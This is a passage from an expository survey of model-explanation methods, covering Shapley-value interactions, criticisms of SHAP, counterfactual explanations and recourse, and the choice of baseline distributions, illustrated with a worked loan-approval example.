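| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
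| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Reading comprehension, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Questions on Wikipedia articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

A negative R² means that a surrogate predicts worse than always guessing the average output. The test puts SHAP at a disadvantage because random masking usually removes about half the words, while the Shapley kernel gives most weight to versions that keep very few or nearly all of them. The comparison with LIME is fairer, and SPEX's advantage over LIME ranges from slight to large.

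Interactions can also suggest why a model made a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that "you should not pull the lever". SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both appearances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This fits the researchers' suspicion that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle, but doesn't prove it.

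Tens of thousands of queries to a large model take a lot of compute. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold with no loss of fidelity. They found that important interactions tend to contain smaller important ones. When they removed one word from an important group, the remaining group was also among the most important more than 80% of the time. Gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) learn this kind of pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's outputs and then reads the interactions off the trees. About 200 interactions are enough to match the fidelity of the full set.

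ProxySPEX works less well when large interactions don't contain smaller ones. Its results also describe the trees, which may differ from the language model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues address the second problem in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) by estimating interactions in the trees' errors and adding them back. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. However, the correction is noisy, particularly for interactions among three or more features, and they recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

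None of these methods solves the problem of how to present its results. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores, and few people could make sense of a list of 200.

### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva object that even exact Shapley values can be misleading. Their argument uses minimal rules, which are sets of feature values that guarantee the decision but stop guaranteeing it if any value is left out. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule and irrelevant if it appears in none. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero.

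A version of the problem arises for an applicant with an income of 32, debt of 5 and savings of 5. The lender refuses, and the only minimal rule is "income is 32 and savings are 5", so the low debt is irrelevant. SHAP normally compares a case with an average over many others. If the eight mixtures are the background, the average decision is 5/8 of an approval, and the Shapley values divide the fall from 5/8 to 0 into −0.42 for savings, −0.29 for income and +0.08 for debt.

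The +0.08 is defensible because a low debt does help some applicants, and the positive sign correctly indicates that it did not cause the refusal. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects this defence for its own example, a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value, because that feature plays no part in changing the decision either. The objection is weaker in the lender's case, where the applicant could get approval by raising income alone, but only because the debt is already low.

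*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) shows that, in a single classifier, a feature that is crucial to the decision can have a Shapley value of zero while a feature that has no role in explaining or altering the decision has the largest absolute value. This weakens another defense of Shapley values, that they measure something different from relevance and so a disagreement between the two proves nothing, because it is hard to see what kind of importance such values could be measuring. But these examples are constructed. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no inputs, there are functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones, but it leaves how common such functions are to future research.

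Better estimation would not fix this problem, since the examples use exact values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) distinguishes it from most other reported faults of SHAP, which the paper attributes to the software. *The Explanation Game* (2025) narrows the criticism to the payoff function that SHAP uses, and does not fault Shapley's way of dividing a payoff. It advises against using existing versions of SHAP where rigour is essential, and proposes a new way to calculate the values. Marques-Silva presented a corrected method, nuSHAP, in the July 2026 talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

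### Answers to the wrong question

Kumar and colleagues object more broadly that Shapley values often don't answer the questions people ask. When SHAP uses an average as its baseline, its values explain why the model gave this output rather than the average output. But an applicant wouldn't ask why the lender didn't give them 5/8 of an approval, because no applicant can receive that.

As a remedy, Merrick and Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, propose comparing the case with a chosen reference case, as in the six orders with the comparison applicant. This makes the contrast meaningful, but each value still averages over several different comparisons. A reader can't tell from the refused applicant's values of −2/3 for savings and −1/6 for income that raising savings alone would win approval but raising income alone would not.

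The values also depend on what the investigator counts as a feature. If the investigator combines income and debt into one feature, "affordability", then it and savings each receive −1/2. Savings previously received −2/3, although the lender's rule is the same. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar effect when one feature is an exact copy of another. If absent features take the values that the present ones predict, including the copy changes how much the other features receive. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore report different figures.

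One response is to average only over orders in which causes join before their effects, so a copy known to be an effect of the original gets no credit. This requires causal knowledge the investigator may not have, and the method no longer satisfies the symmetry axiom.

Shapley values are easiest to interpret when the model adds up independent features. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that each value is then the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is close to what most people would expect. But if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature receives an equal share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest.

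The gap matters most to someone who wants a better result. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model gives a score of 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* varies around an average of 0 and the average score is also 0. A person with *x* = 1 scores 2, so *x* has a Shapley value of +2. That person might conclude that a higher *x* would raise the score further, but any change to *x* would lower it. Kumar and colleagues note that Shapley-value methods do not claim to recommend actions, but people can easily read a positive Shapley value as advice to move the input further in the same direction.

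## Finding the smallest change that alters the decision

A refused applicant who wants advice needs to know which changes would lead to approval. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed these explanations partly with European data protection law in mind, give them a standard form: the model gave this output because certain features had certain values, and if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same, the output would have been different.

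A counterfactual is valid if the change really does alter the output, and minimal if no smaller change would.

### Searching for the nearest approval

Training a neural network means holding the examples fixed and adjusting the weights. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. For a case *x*, a model *f* and a desired output *y*′, they look for the altered input *x*′ that minimises

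λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving away from the original case. The search begins with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to the target. Suppose the lender's output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the nearest approved application is at a distance of 2 from the original. The total penalty is λ for leaving the application unchanged and 2 for moving to the nearest approval, so the unchanged application scores better until λ exceeds 2. Because a search can end at a poor answer, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

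They measure distance by

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*. To calculate it, they find the feature's median in the data, measure how far each person's value is from that median, and take the median of those distances. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute changes, rather than their squares, also tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which are easier to communicate.

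If the lender's median absolute deviations are 8 for income, 4 for debt and 10 for savings, the refused applicant has two main routes to approval:

| Change | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 32 to 40 and debt from 14 to 10 | 8 ÷ 8 + 4 ÷ 4 | 2 |
| Savings from 5 to 30 | 25 ÷ 10 | 2.5 |

The nearest counterfactual is "If your income had been 40 and your debt 10, the lender would have approved your application." It doesn't include savings, although two thirds of the rejection was attributed to savings using Shapley values.

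### Why the Shapley values point to savings

Both answers are correct because they address different questions. The Shapley values give savings the largest share because savings can secure approval without help from the other features. They don't account for how hard it would be to save the money. The counterfactual search finds the smallest change that leads to approval, and adding 25,000 pounds of savings counts as a large change. If the median absolute deviation of savings were 15,000 pounds instead of 10,000, the savings route would have a distance of 1.67 and become the nearest counterfactual, but the Shapley values would not change.

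Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, offer two scores that help to separate these questions. A feature's sufficiency score is the probability that changing it would turn a refusal into an approval. Its necessity score is the probability that changing it the other way would turn an approval into a refusal. The eight mixtures of the refused and comparison applicants give these scores, if all eight are equally likely and changing one feature leaves the others alone:

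| Feature | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Debt | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Savings | 1 | 3/4 |

Savings have the highest score in both columns, which agrees with the Shapley values. But each score describes only one feature, so the table doesn't show that changing income and debt together is also certain to get the refused applicant approved.

### Students with impossible records

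The choice of distance can also make the difference between a sensible answer and an absurd one. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance exam score and their race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then asked what would give each student an average predicted grade. One white student with a below-average prediction received these answers:

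| Method | Grade-point average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 2.7 | 18.3 | 0 |
| Squared distance | 2.9 | 18.4 | −1.0 |
| Squared distance, race forced to be 0 or 1 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 0 |
| The same, with each feature divided by its standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 | 0 |
| Absolute distance divided by median absolute deviation, race forced to be 0 or 1 | 2.7 | 34.9 | 0 |

The first search treated race as an ordinary number and gave the student a race of −1 and other students values such as 0.3 and 0.9. The next version ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, then kept the answer that required the smaller change. It produced a grade-point average of 8.4 because it treated a change of one grade point as equal to a change of one exam point. Rescaling solved that problem. The last method changed only the exam score, so the student's explanation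 fit in one sentence: "If your LSAT was 34.9, you would have an average predicted score."

Every row, including the impossible ones, meets the mathematical objective. The same optimisation, applied to photographs, finds adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a model mislabel them. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must come from a world that is possible as well as close. They do not think the method is ready to explain decisions about images.

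### What a change of race shows

In the final law-school results, all five counterfactuals came from the same model. Those for the two black students changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, while none of those for the three white students changed race.

A minimal counterfactual that changes race proves that the model's output depends on race for that person. Suppose the counterfactual changes both a student's race and exam score. Restoring the original race while keeping the new score gives a smaller change, which must fail because the counterfactual was the smallest change that worked. The model therefore gives different outputs to two students who differ only in race. Since a search may not find the true minimum, the investigator should check by submitting the version with the original race and the new score.

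A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether race matters, because it describes only one way to change the output. Suppose the lender also approves anyone from group A with an income of at least 30, and the refused applicant belongs to group B. Changing the group alone would now lead to approval. But if the distance formula counts a change of group as 3, the nearest counterfactual is still the one that changes income and debt, at a distance of 2. The applicant would receive a true explanation that shows no sign of discrimination.

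The investigator has to choose the penalty for changing a person's group, because the median absolute deviation often can't be used to set it. When more than half of the people in the data belong to the same group, the deviation is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. A lender that wanted to hide the role of group in its decisions could set the penalty so high that its explanations never mention group.

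Wachter and colleagues add that a decision's dependence on race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since it may be legally justified. They expect statistical analysis of many decisions to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual ones.

### Offering several counterfactuals

One remedy for a one-sided explanation is to provide several counterfactuals that differ from one another. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method for this called DiCE. It searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once, by minimising

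average loss + λ₁ × average distance from *x* − λ₂ × diversity

The loss falls to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the decision threshold, so the search gains nothing by recommending a much higher income than the applicant needs. For two counterfactuals at a distance *D* from each other, the diversity is

1 − [1 ÷ (1 + *D*)]²

For larger sets, DiCE uses the determinant of a table of these similarities. The refused applicant's two counterfactuals are 4.5 apart in total, or 1.5 when averaged over the three features as DiCE does. Their similarity is therefore 0.4, and their diversity is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If the second counterfactual differed from the first only in having an income of 41 instead of 40, the diversity would be 0.08, and if the two were identical, it would be zero.

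Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, credit and criminal justice. Nearly all the counterfactuals it generated were valid and distinct, even when the researchers requested ten. Methods without a diversity term produced duplicates or failed more often as the number requested rose. On one loan dataset, DiCE's counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse as those of the other methods. DiCE's counterfactuals were also further from the original case, because a more varied set has to include some larger changes.

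A set of counterfactuals can reveal several things about a model at once. For one person in the COMPAS data, the counterfactuals showed that a model trained to decide bail would have granted it if the defendant had been white, or if the charge had been a misdemeanour rather than a felony. The defendant could not act on either, but the dependence on race is a warning about the model. In another dataset, some counterfactuals suggested that a person get married to earn more than $50,000, probably because of a correlation in the data between marriage and higher income.

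The researchers also tested how well the counterfactuals alone could be used to predict nearby decisions. They simulated a reader with a simple program that assumes each new case gets the same decision as the most similar example. With at most ten counterfactuals, the program was about as accurate as LIME's surrogate, which used 5,000 samples. This test measures how much information the examples contain, but people may use that information less well than the program did.

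### Searching with queries alone

Wachter and colleagues' search and the original version of DiCE both use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes. Someone who can only query the model cannot calculate gradients directly. If the model returns a score, they can estimate the gradients by making small changes to the input and measuring how the score changes. But the lender returns only "approve" or "refuse", and small changes to the refused applicant's figures never alter the answer, so the estimated gradient is zero and does not show which figures to change.

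Other searches need no gradients. The software library for DiCE includes one that changes randomly chosen features and queries the model to see whether the decision flips. *GLANCE* (2024) used this random search to generate counterfactuals for a black box, rejecting the library's genetic algorithm as too slow. By contrast, *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) used the genetic algorithm because it performed substantially better in early trials. Random search is simple but inefficient, particularly if a decision flips only when several features change together.

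Once a search has found any valid change, the investigator can often shrink it with a few more queries. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant with savings of £5,000 but approves with savings of £35,000. The investigator can try a value halfway between, keep the half in which the decision changes, and repeat. Five queries are enough to find the threshold of £30,000 to the nearest thousand pounds. This works only if the range contains a single threshold. If the lender also approved savings of £12,000 to £15,000, the investigator could miss that smaller change.

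Proving that a counterfactual is minimal is much harder than checking that it is valid. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) studies this problem for models with yes-or-no features, assuming that the investigator knows the model's full formula. Checking that a change alters the decision takes time proportional to the number of features. Checking that no closer change would do so is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of features. An investigator who sees only the model's answers has even less information. In practice, the change reported as the smallest is usually the smallest one the search found, and a smaller one may exist.

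### Following a path through real cases

Even a minimal counterfactual may describe a person unlike anyone in the data. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue in *FACE* that such a counterfactual may be unachievable, and that a model's decisions are less reliable where it had few training examples. An applicant who made the suggested changes might get the loan and then default on it.

Poyiadzi and colleagues also want a realistic route from the applicant's situation to the recommended one. They illustrate this with two possible counterfactuals that both resemble many real cases. The nearer one lies across a gap in the data with hardly any cases. The other is further away, but an unbroken chain of similar cases leads to it. They prefer the second because the chain suggests that people can make the transition in small steps.

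FACE, an algorithm by Poyiadzi and colleagues, treats each record in a dataset as a point and links points that are close together. A link is longer when the two records are farther apart and when data is scarcer around their midpoint. The user can remove links that represent impossible changes, such as growing younger, or changes the applicant is unwilling to make, such as getting divorced. Among the records that receive the desired decision with enough confidence, FACE finds the one with the shortest path from the applicant. It returns this real record and the intermediate cases along the path. When FACE was applied to an image of a handwritten zero, the path passed through other zeros before it reached an eight.

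FACE needs a dataset of other people's records as well as query access, and it fails if no chain connects the applicant to a suitable record. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) compared FACE with DiCE on a dataset of credit card defaults, using three types of model. FACE succeeded in 45% to 54% of cases and DiCE in at least 99%, but the paths to DiCE's counterfactuals were about six times as long as FACE's. The paper's own method, StEP, recommends one short step at a time. It succeeded in every case, and its paths were not much longer than FACE's.

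### Changes a person can make

An applicant still can't tell from a plausible record what to do. Researchers use "recourse" to mean a set of actions that would lead to a better decision. In one of the first works on recourse, Ustun and colleagues looked for a sequence of actions that would flip the decision of a linear model, according to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A recourse method has to exclude features that nobody can change, and let features such as age change in only one direction. DiCE lets the user fix some features and set limits on others.

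These restrictions do not account for the side effects of an action. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) argues that an action is an intervention in the world, which can alter features other than the one the person sets out to change. The nearest counterfactual may therefore be a poor guide to action, or may be impossible to achieve.

Suppose the refused applicant uses half of any pay rise to pay off debt. Earning 8 more would then also reduce the debt by 4, so the applicant could get the loan through one action with a distance of 1. The usual formula counts two changes and gives a distance of 2. Suppose instead that the better-paid job requires a car, which the applicant buys with a loan of 4. An applicant who takes the job and pays off 4 of the original debt still owes 14, and the lender refuses again.

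Querying the lender's program cannot reveal these effects. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, a complete account of how the features affect one another. A later method needs only a diagram of which features affect which, and offers recourse that is likely to work. Galhotra and colleagues take a similar approach, using records of the model's inputs and outputs and partial knowledge of the causal diagram to find the smallest set of actions with a high probability of success.

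Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave causes out. They point out that counterfactuals can help people find errors in their own data. If the lender had recorded the refused applicant's debt as 14 by mistake, correcting the record would not change the applicant's income, so treating the features as independent would be reasonable. They also doubt that companies could build accurate causal models and explain them to the public. These are good reasons to use counterfactuals as explanations, but an applicant who is about to change jobs because of one can take little reassurance from them.

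### How far the advice extends

Similar applicants can receive very different advice. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debt as the refused applicant, but savings of 9 and 11, a difference of 2,000 pounds. For the first, raising savings to 30 has a distance of 2.1, so the nearest counterfactual changes income and debt instead. For the second, the distance is 1.9, so the nearest counterfactual changes only savings.

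In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) regard differences in recommended actions as unfair if one person's are much harder than another's. They show that counterfactuals tend to become less stable as the number of features grows. For a linear model with *d* features, adding random noise with a variance of 1 to each feature moves the nearest counterfactual by an average squared distance of *d* − 1. They recommend counterfactuals that resemble real data over the nearest ones, and found evidence that the former are more stable.

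People may also assume that the advice covers more situations than it does. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine an applicant who is told to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that being two years older will make no difference and that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough. Neither assumption follows from the counterfactual, which gives the decision for only one set of inputs. In a complex model, moving further in the recommended direction can lead to another refusal.

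Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour unless it is stable, meaning that either the decision stays favourable throughout a region around the counterfactual or the same change works for every case in a region around the original. The refused applicant's nearest counterfactual meets neither condition because it is exactly at the threshold. The lender would refuse an applicant with an income of 39.9, and the same increase of 8 would not help an applicant who started at 31.9. A counterfactual with an income of 42 and a debt of 9 would be slightly further away but stable, since small changes in any direction would not reverse the approval.

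Their solution is an explanation card that states the limits of the advice. One example, based on a German credit dataset, recommends savings of 100 Deutschmarks. It says that any higher amount will also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that other changes, such as a new job, may affect the result. For the lender, a card could say "any income of at least 40 with any debt of at most 10". The company that runs the model can work out such regions from the decision boundary, but an outsider would have to estimate them from many queries.

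### When the lender retrains the model

A card describes only the current model, and the lender may replace that model before the applicant has finished saving. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often counterfactuals remain valid after such changes. They trained small neural networks on four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network, covering eight kinds of change, including retraining from a different random start, retraining on a resampled dataset, and randomly adjusting the weights slightly. They then tested the original counterfactuals on the altered versions.

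On average, between 52% and 68% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid, depending on the dataset, but retraining from a different random start altered only 4.6% of the models' predictions on ordinary test cases. This is probably because the nearest counterfactuals sit next to the decision boundary, so even a slight shift in the boundary can invalidate them. If retraining moves the lender's income threshold from 40 to 41, few applicants will be affected, but everyone who aimed for exactly 40 will be refused.

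More robust methods place counterfactuals further past the decision boundary. One such method, RobX, queries the model on random variations of a proposed counterfactual. If the outputs vary too much, it moves the counterfactual towards a real case in a more stable area. On every dataset, at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals remained valid after each kind of change to the model. On data about home-equity credit, however, they were more than twice as far from the original case as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. An applicant would have to do far more than the current model requires to guard against rejection by a future one.

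Some methods mathematically guarantee that a counterfactual will remain valid after the model changes, but the guarantee's usefulness depends on the kind of change it covers. APΔS is designed to withstand small changes to a network's weights. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after the network was retrained from a different random start. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) also guarantees validity for model changes up to a stated size. Loan applicants can rely on such a guarantee only if they know that the lender's next update will stay within that limit.

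Lenders may also update their models repeatedly as new data arrive. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) finds that both ordinary and robust counterfactuals lose validity under continuous change. It proposes repairing them after each update, which takes less computation than generating new ones. But a repaired counterfactual gives the applicant a new target, perhaps after a year of working towards the old one. The lender could avoid this by promising to honour its original advice for a fixed period.

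### Properties that conflict

Some of these difficulties would remain even with a perfect search and a model that never changed. Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties people might want from a method for producing counterfactuals, and identify seven combinations of these properties that no method can satisfy for every model.

One such combination consists of three properties:

- **Success:** the method always provides at least one explanation.
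- **Novelty:** the explanation contains only values that differ from the person's current ones.
- **Strong validity:** every case with the values in the explanation receives a different decision from the person's current one.

If a benefit is only for couples in which exactly one partner works, a couple in which neither works is refused. This couple would qualify if the first partner found a job, but "the first partner works" is not strongly valid, because it also describes couples in which both work, and they are refused. The same is true of "the second partner works". "Both partners work" leads to another refusal. So no explanation made up of new values can guarantee a different decision for every couple it describes.

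The same scheme shows why a method that uses only new values cannot always give the same explanation to everyone with the same decision. To change the decision, a couple with no jobs needs one partner to start work, while a couple with two jobs needs one to stop.

A weaker form of validity removes the first conflict by requiring only that the new values change the decision for this couple if everything else stays the same. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including those of Wachter et al. and Mothilal et al., provide explanations of this kind. The methods differ mainly in how they rank the possible changes. Such explanations exist whenever the model can give more than one decision, but a change that works for one person may fail for another.

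This is one of five types of counterfactual that Amgoud and Cooper distinguish. Another type, the necessary reason, lists some of the person's current values, and replacing those with any others would always alter the decision. Amgoud and Cooper argue that people would find necessary reasons more useful, because a short statement covers many possible changes. But necessary reasons do not always exist. The refused applicant has none, because the lender would still refuse if income, debt and savings each improved by one pound.

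## Choosing which alternative inputs to compare

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual searches all depend on a model's outputs for inputs that never occurred. One mixture of the two loan applicants had an income of 50, a debt of 14 and savings of 5, which may not match any real person. The lender's program handles this mixture properly because its rule covers every combination. A neural network also produces an output for any input, but it was trained on real cases, so its outputs for unfamiliar combinations can be arbitrary. Investigators therefore have to choose which alternative inputs to use, and their choice can completely change the explanation.

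### Filling in an absent feature

Suppose a second lender's program approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else. The lender also records whether applicants live in the north or the south, but the program ignores this. Its ten past applicants were:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 4 | 1 |
| Low income | 1 | 4 |

The program refuses a southern applicant with a low income. To calculate Shapley values for this refusal, an investigator has to choose what to substitute for the applicant's income or district when the calculation leaves it out.

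The simplest choice is a fixed baseline. If the baseline is a northern applicant with a high income, income receives −1 and district receives 0. If the baseline is a northern applicant with a low income, both receive 0, because the program refuses that applicant too.

Zero is a common baseline for numerical features, but its meaning can be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If the data records men as 0, a man's gender receives an attribution of zero. If it records men as 1, an equivalent model gives the same man's gender an attribution of −10. Using the average person as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but the baseline's gender is then halfway between male and female.

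Another option is to average over many values. With independent draws, the investigator takes the absent features from past records without regard to the known features. Software usually takes all the absent features from a single record, which preserves their relationships to each other but not to the known features. In this example, an investigator who knows only that the applicant is southern averages the decision over the incomes in all ten records, and the average stays at 0.5. The attribution is therefore 0 for district and −0.5 for income.

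Correlated draws use only values that are plausible given the known features. Only one of the five southern applicants has a high income, so learning the district lowers the average decision from 0.5 to 0.2, and then learning the income lowers it to 0. If income is learned first, it lowers the average from 0.5 to 0 and district adds nothing. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders gives −0.35 for income and −0.15 for district.

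The investigator could also average over real applicants who match the known features. With these ten records, this gives the same result as correlated draws. But if the lender had recorded exact incomes and full addresses, no other applicant would match on either feature. Whichever feature came first would then account for the whole fall of 0.5, so each feature would be assigned −0.25.

| Source of the alternative inputs | Income | District |
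|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: high income, north | −1 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline: low income, north | 0 | 0 |
| Independent draws | −0.5 | 0 |
| Correlated draws | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| Exact matches, when every value is unique | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, exact matching gave all ten the same attribution. Counting near matches as well makes the attributions less sensitive to noise, but the results then depend on how near a match has to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide this.

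Drawing correlated values avoids the need for matches but requires a model of how the features vary together. An investigator can assume a standard statistical distribution, train a generative model to produce realistic values, or train a model to predict the black box's average output directly from the known features. The last approach works best with a separate model for each group of features, so eight features require 254 models. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoided this training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of the tests, and in the rest it was only slightly worse than the best method and much faster. It is hard to tell how accurate any of these estimates are on real data, because the true distribution is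 unknown.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether the district in this example should receive any credit. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using correlated draws, and KernelSHAP used independent draws only as an easier approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should be defined using independent draws.

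Their argument separates facts about a person from the values that someone enters into a program. An investigator who types "south" into the lender's form does not make the applicant poorer. The only causes that matter are the values on the form, so setting some of them should leave the others with their usual distribution. In the notation of causal inference,

E[*Y* | do(*X*ₛ = *x*ₛ)] = E[*f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ)]

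where *Y* is the output, *X*ₛ are the features the investigator sets, *X*ᵣ are the rest, and "do" means setting a value rather than observing it. The right-hand side is the average over independent draws. Correlated draws treat the district as evidence about the income, so a feature can receive credit even if the program never reads it. In the simplest case that Janzing and colleagues give, a function returns the first of two yes-or-no inputs that are always equal. Correlated draws divide the credit equally between the two, although the second has no effect.

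Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend correlated draws in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They argue that independent draws combine parts of different cases, and that a neural network may behave unpredictably on the resulting inputs. Two models could make the same decision about every realistic applicant and still receive different explanations, because they differ on applicants who could never exist.

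One test of this used artificial data with a known correct explanation. Each case had 20 features, and in normal cases all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In unusual cases, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the unusual cases with 100% accuracy, so a good explanation should give those five features the most credit. With independent draws, a quarter of the explanations failed to do this at very low noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The error rate was far lower with correlated draws, because the independent draws had combined features from cases with different hidden values and so created unusual cases of their own.

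This is stronger evidence than most experiments in the dispute provide, because those experiments tend to measure accuracy against the values that the favored method is meant to estimate. Janzing and colleagues found that independent draws were more accurate for linear models, but they took the correct attribution to be each feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what independent draws are meant to estimate. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) warns that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, but it measures error against the values that correlated draws would give.

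*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. Independent draws give an explanation that is true to the model, which is what someone needs to understand a particular program. If they are using the model to learn about the world, they need an explanation that is true to the data, which calls for correlated draws.

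They illustrate the first purpose with a model that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent draws. This result was almost inevitable, because for a linear model, Shapley values from independent draws measure how much the prediction changes when a feature moves to its average. The result still shows that an applicant could waste effort on a feature the model does not use.

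For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a linear model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Correlated draws identified more of the 40 genes than independent draws did, because they gave some credit to genes the model didn't use. But the researchers got similar results with independent draws when they trained a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the calculations for correlated draws took six hours on a laptop.

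Correlated draws can give credit to a feature the model never uses, which can help or mislead someone checking for discrimination. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from four features, leaving out body mass index. Correlated draws still gave body mass index some credit, because it is related to features such as waist measurement. They could also reveal that a lender's model relies on stand-ins for a protected characteristic that it never receives. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who sees this credit will wrongly conclude that the model reads the characteristic itself. An auditor can detect stand-ins without making this mistake by calculating the values both with and without correlated draws. In the example, the district's value of 0 without them shows that the program ignores where people live, and its value of −0.15 with them shows that southern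 applicants are still more likely to be refused.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the choice "not a settled matter" and treats the two versions as measures of different things. Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for decision trees, use independent draws by default, whereas Olsen and Christensen describe correlated draws as standard. The two give the same figures only when the features are independent of one another, so a reader needs to know which was used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and want researchers to report theirs. A model's owner can also make such explanations look harmless when the model is not.

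### Replacing words instead of deleting them

The same problem is more obvious in text. When LIME deletes words from "The movie was bad", it may send the classifier "movie bad". The classifier learned from ordinary sentences, so its score for this fragment may reflect the broken grammar as well as the missing words. LIME then fits its surrogate to these unreliable scores. Deletion is least informative when the classifier judges grammar, because nearly every altered version is ungrammatical.

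*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) chooses which words to hide, as LIME does, but asks a large language model to fill the gaps without changing any other words. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets a language model paraphrase the whole text. This may change the vocabulary, tone and grammar at once, making it difficult to tell which change affected the score.

LIME-LLM uses a language model to generate 20 versions of each text. Ten are meant to keep the classifier's original answer, for example by replacing "movie" with "film", and ten are meant to reverse it, for example by replacing "terrible" with "great". For the reversals, the prompt forbids synonyms of important words, since replacing "terrible" with "poor" would be fluent but unlikely to change the answer. LIME-LLM then fits a weighted linear surrogate as LIME does, but it measures closeness to the original by meaning as well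 as wording.

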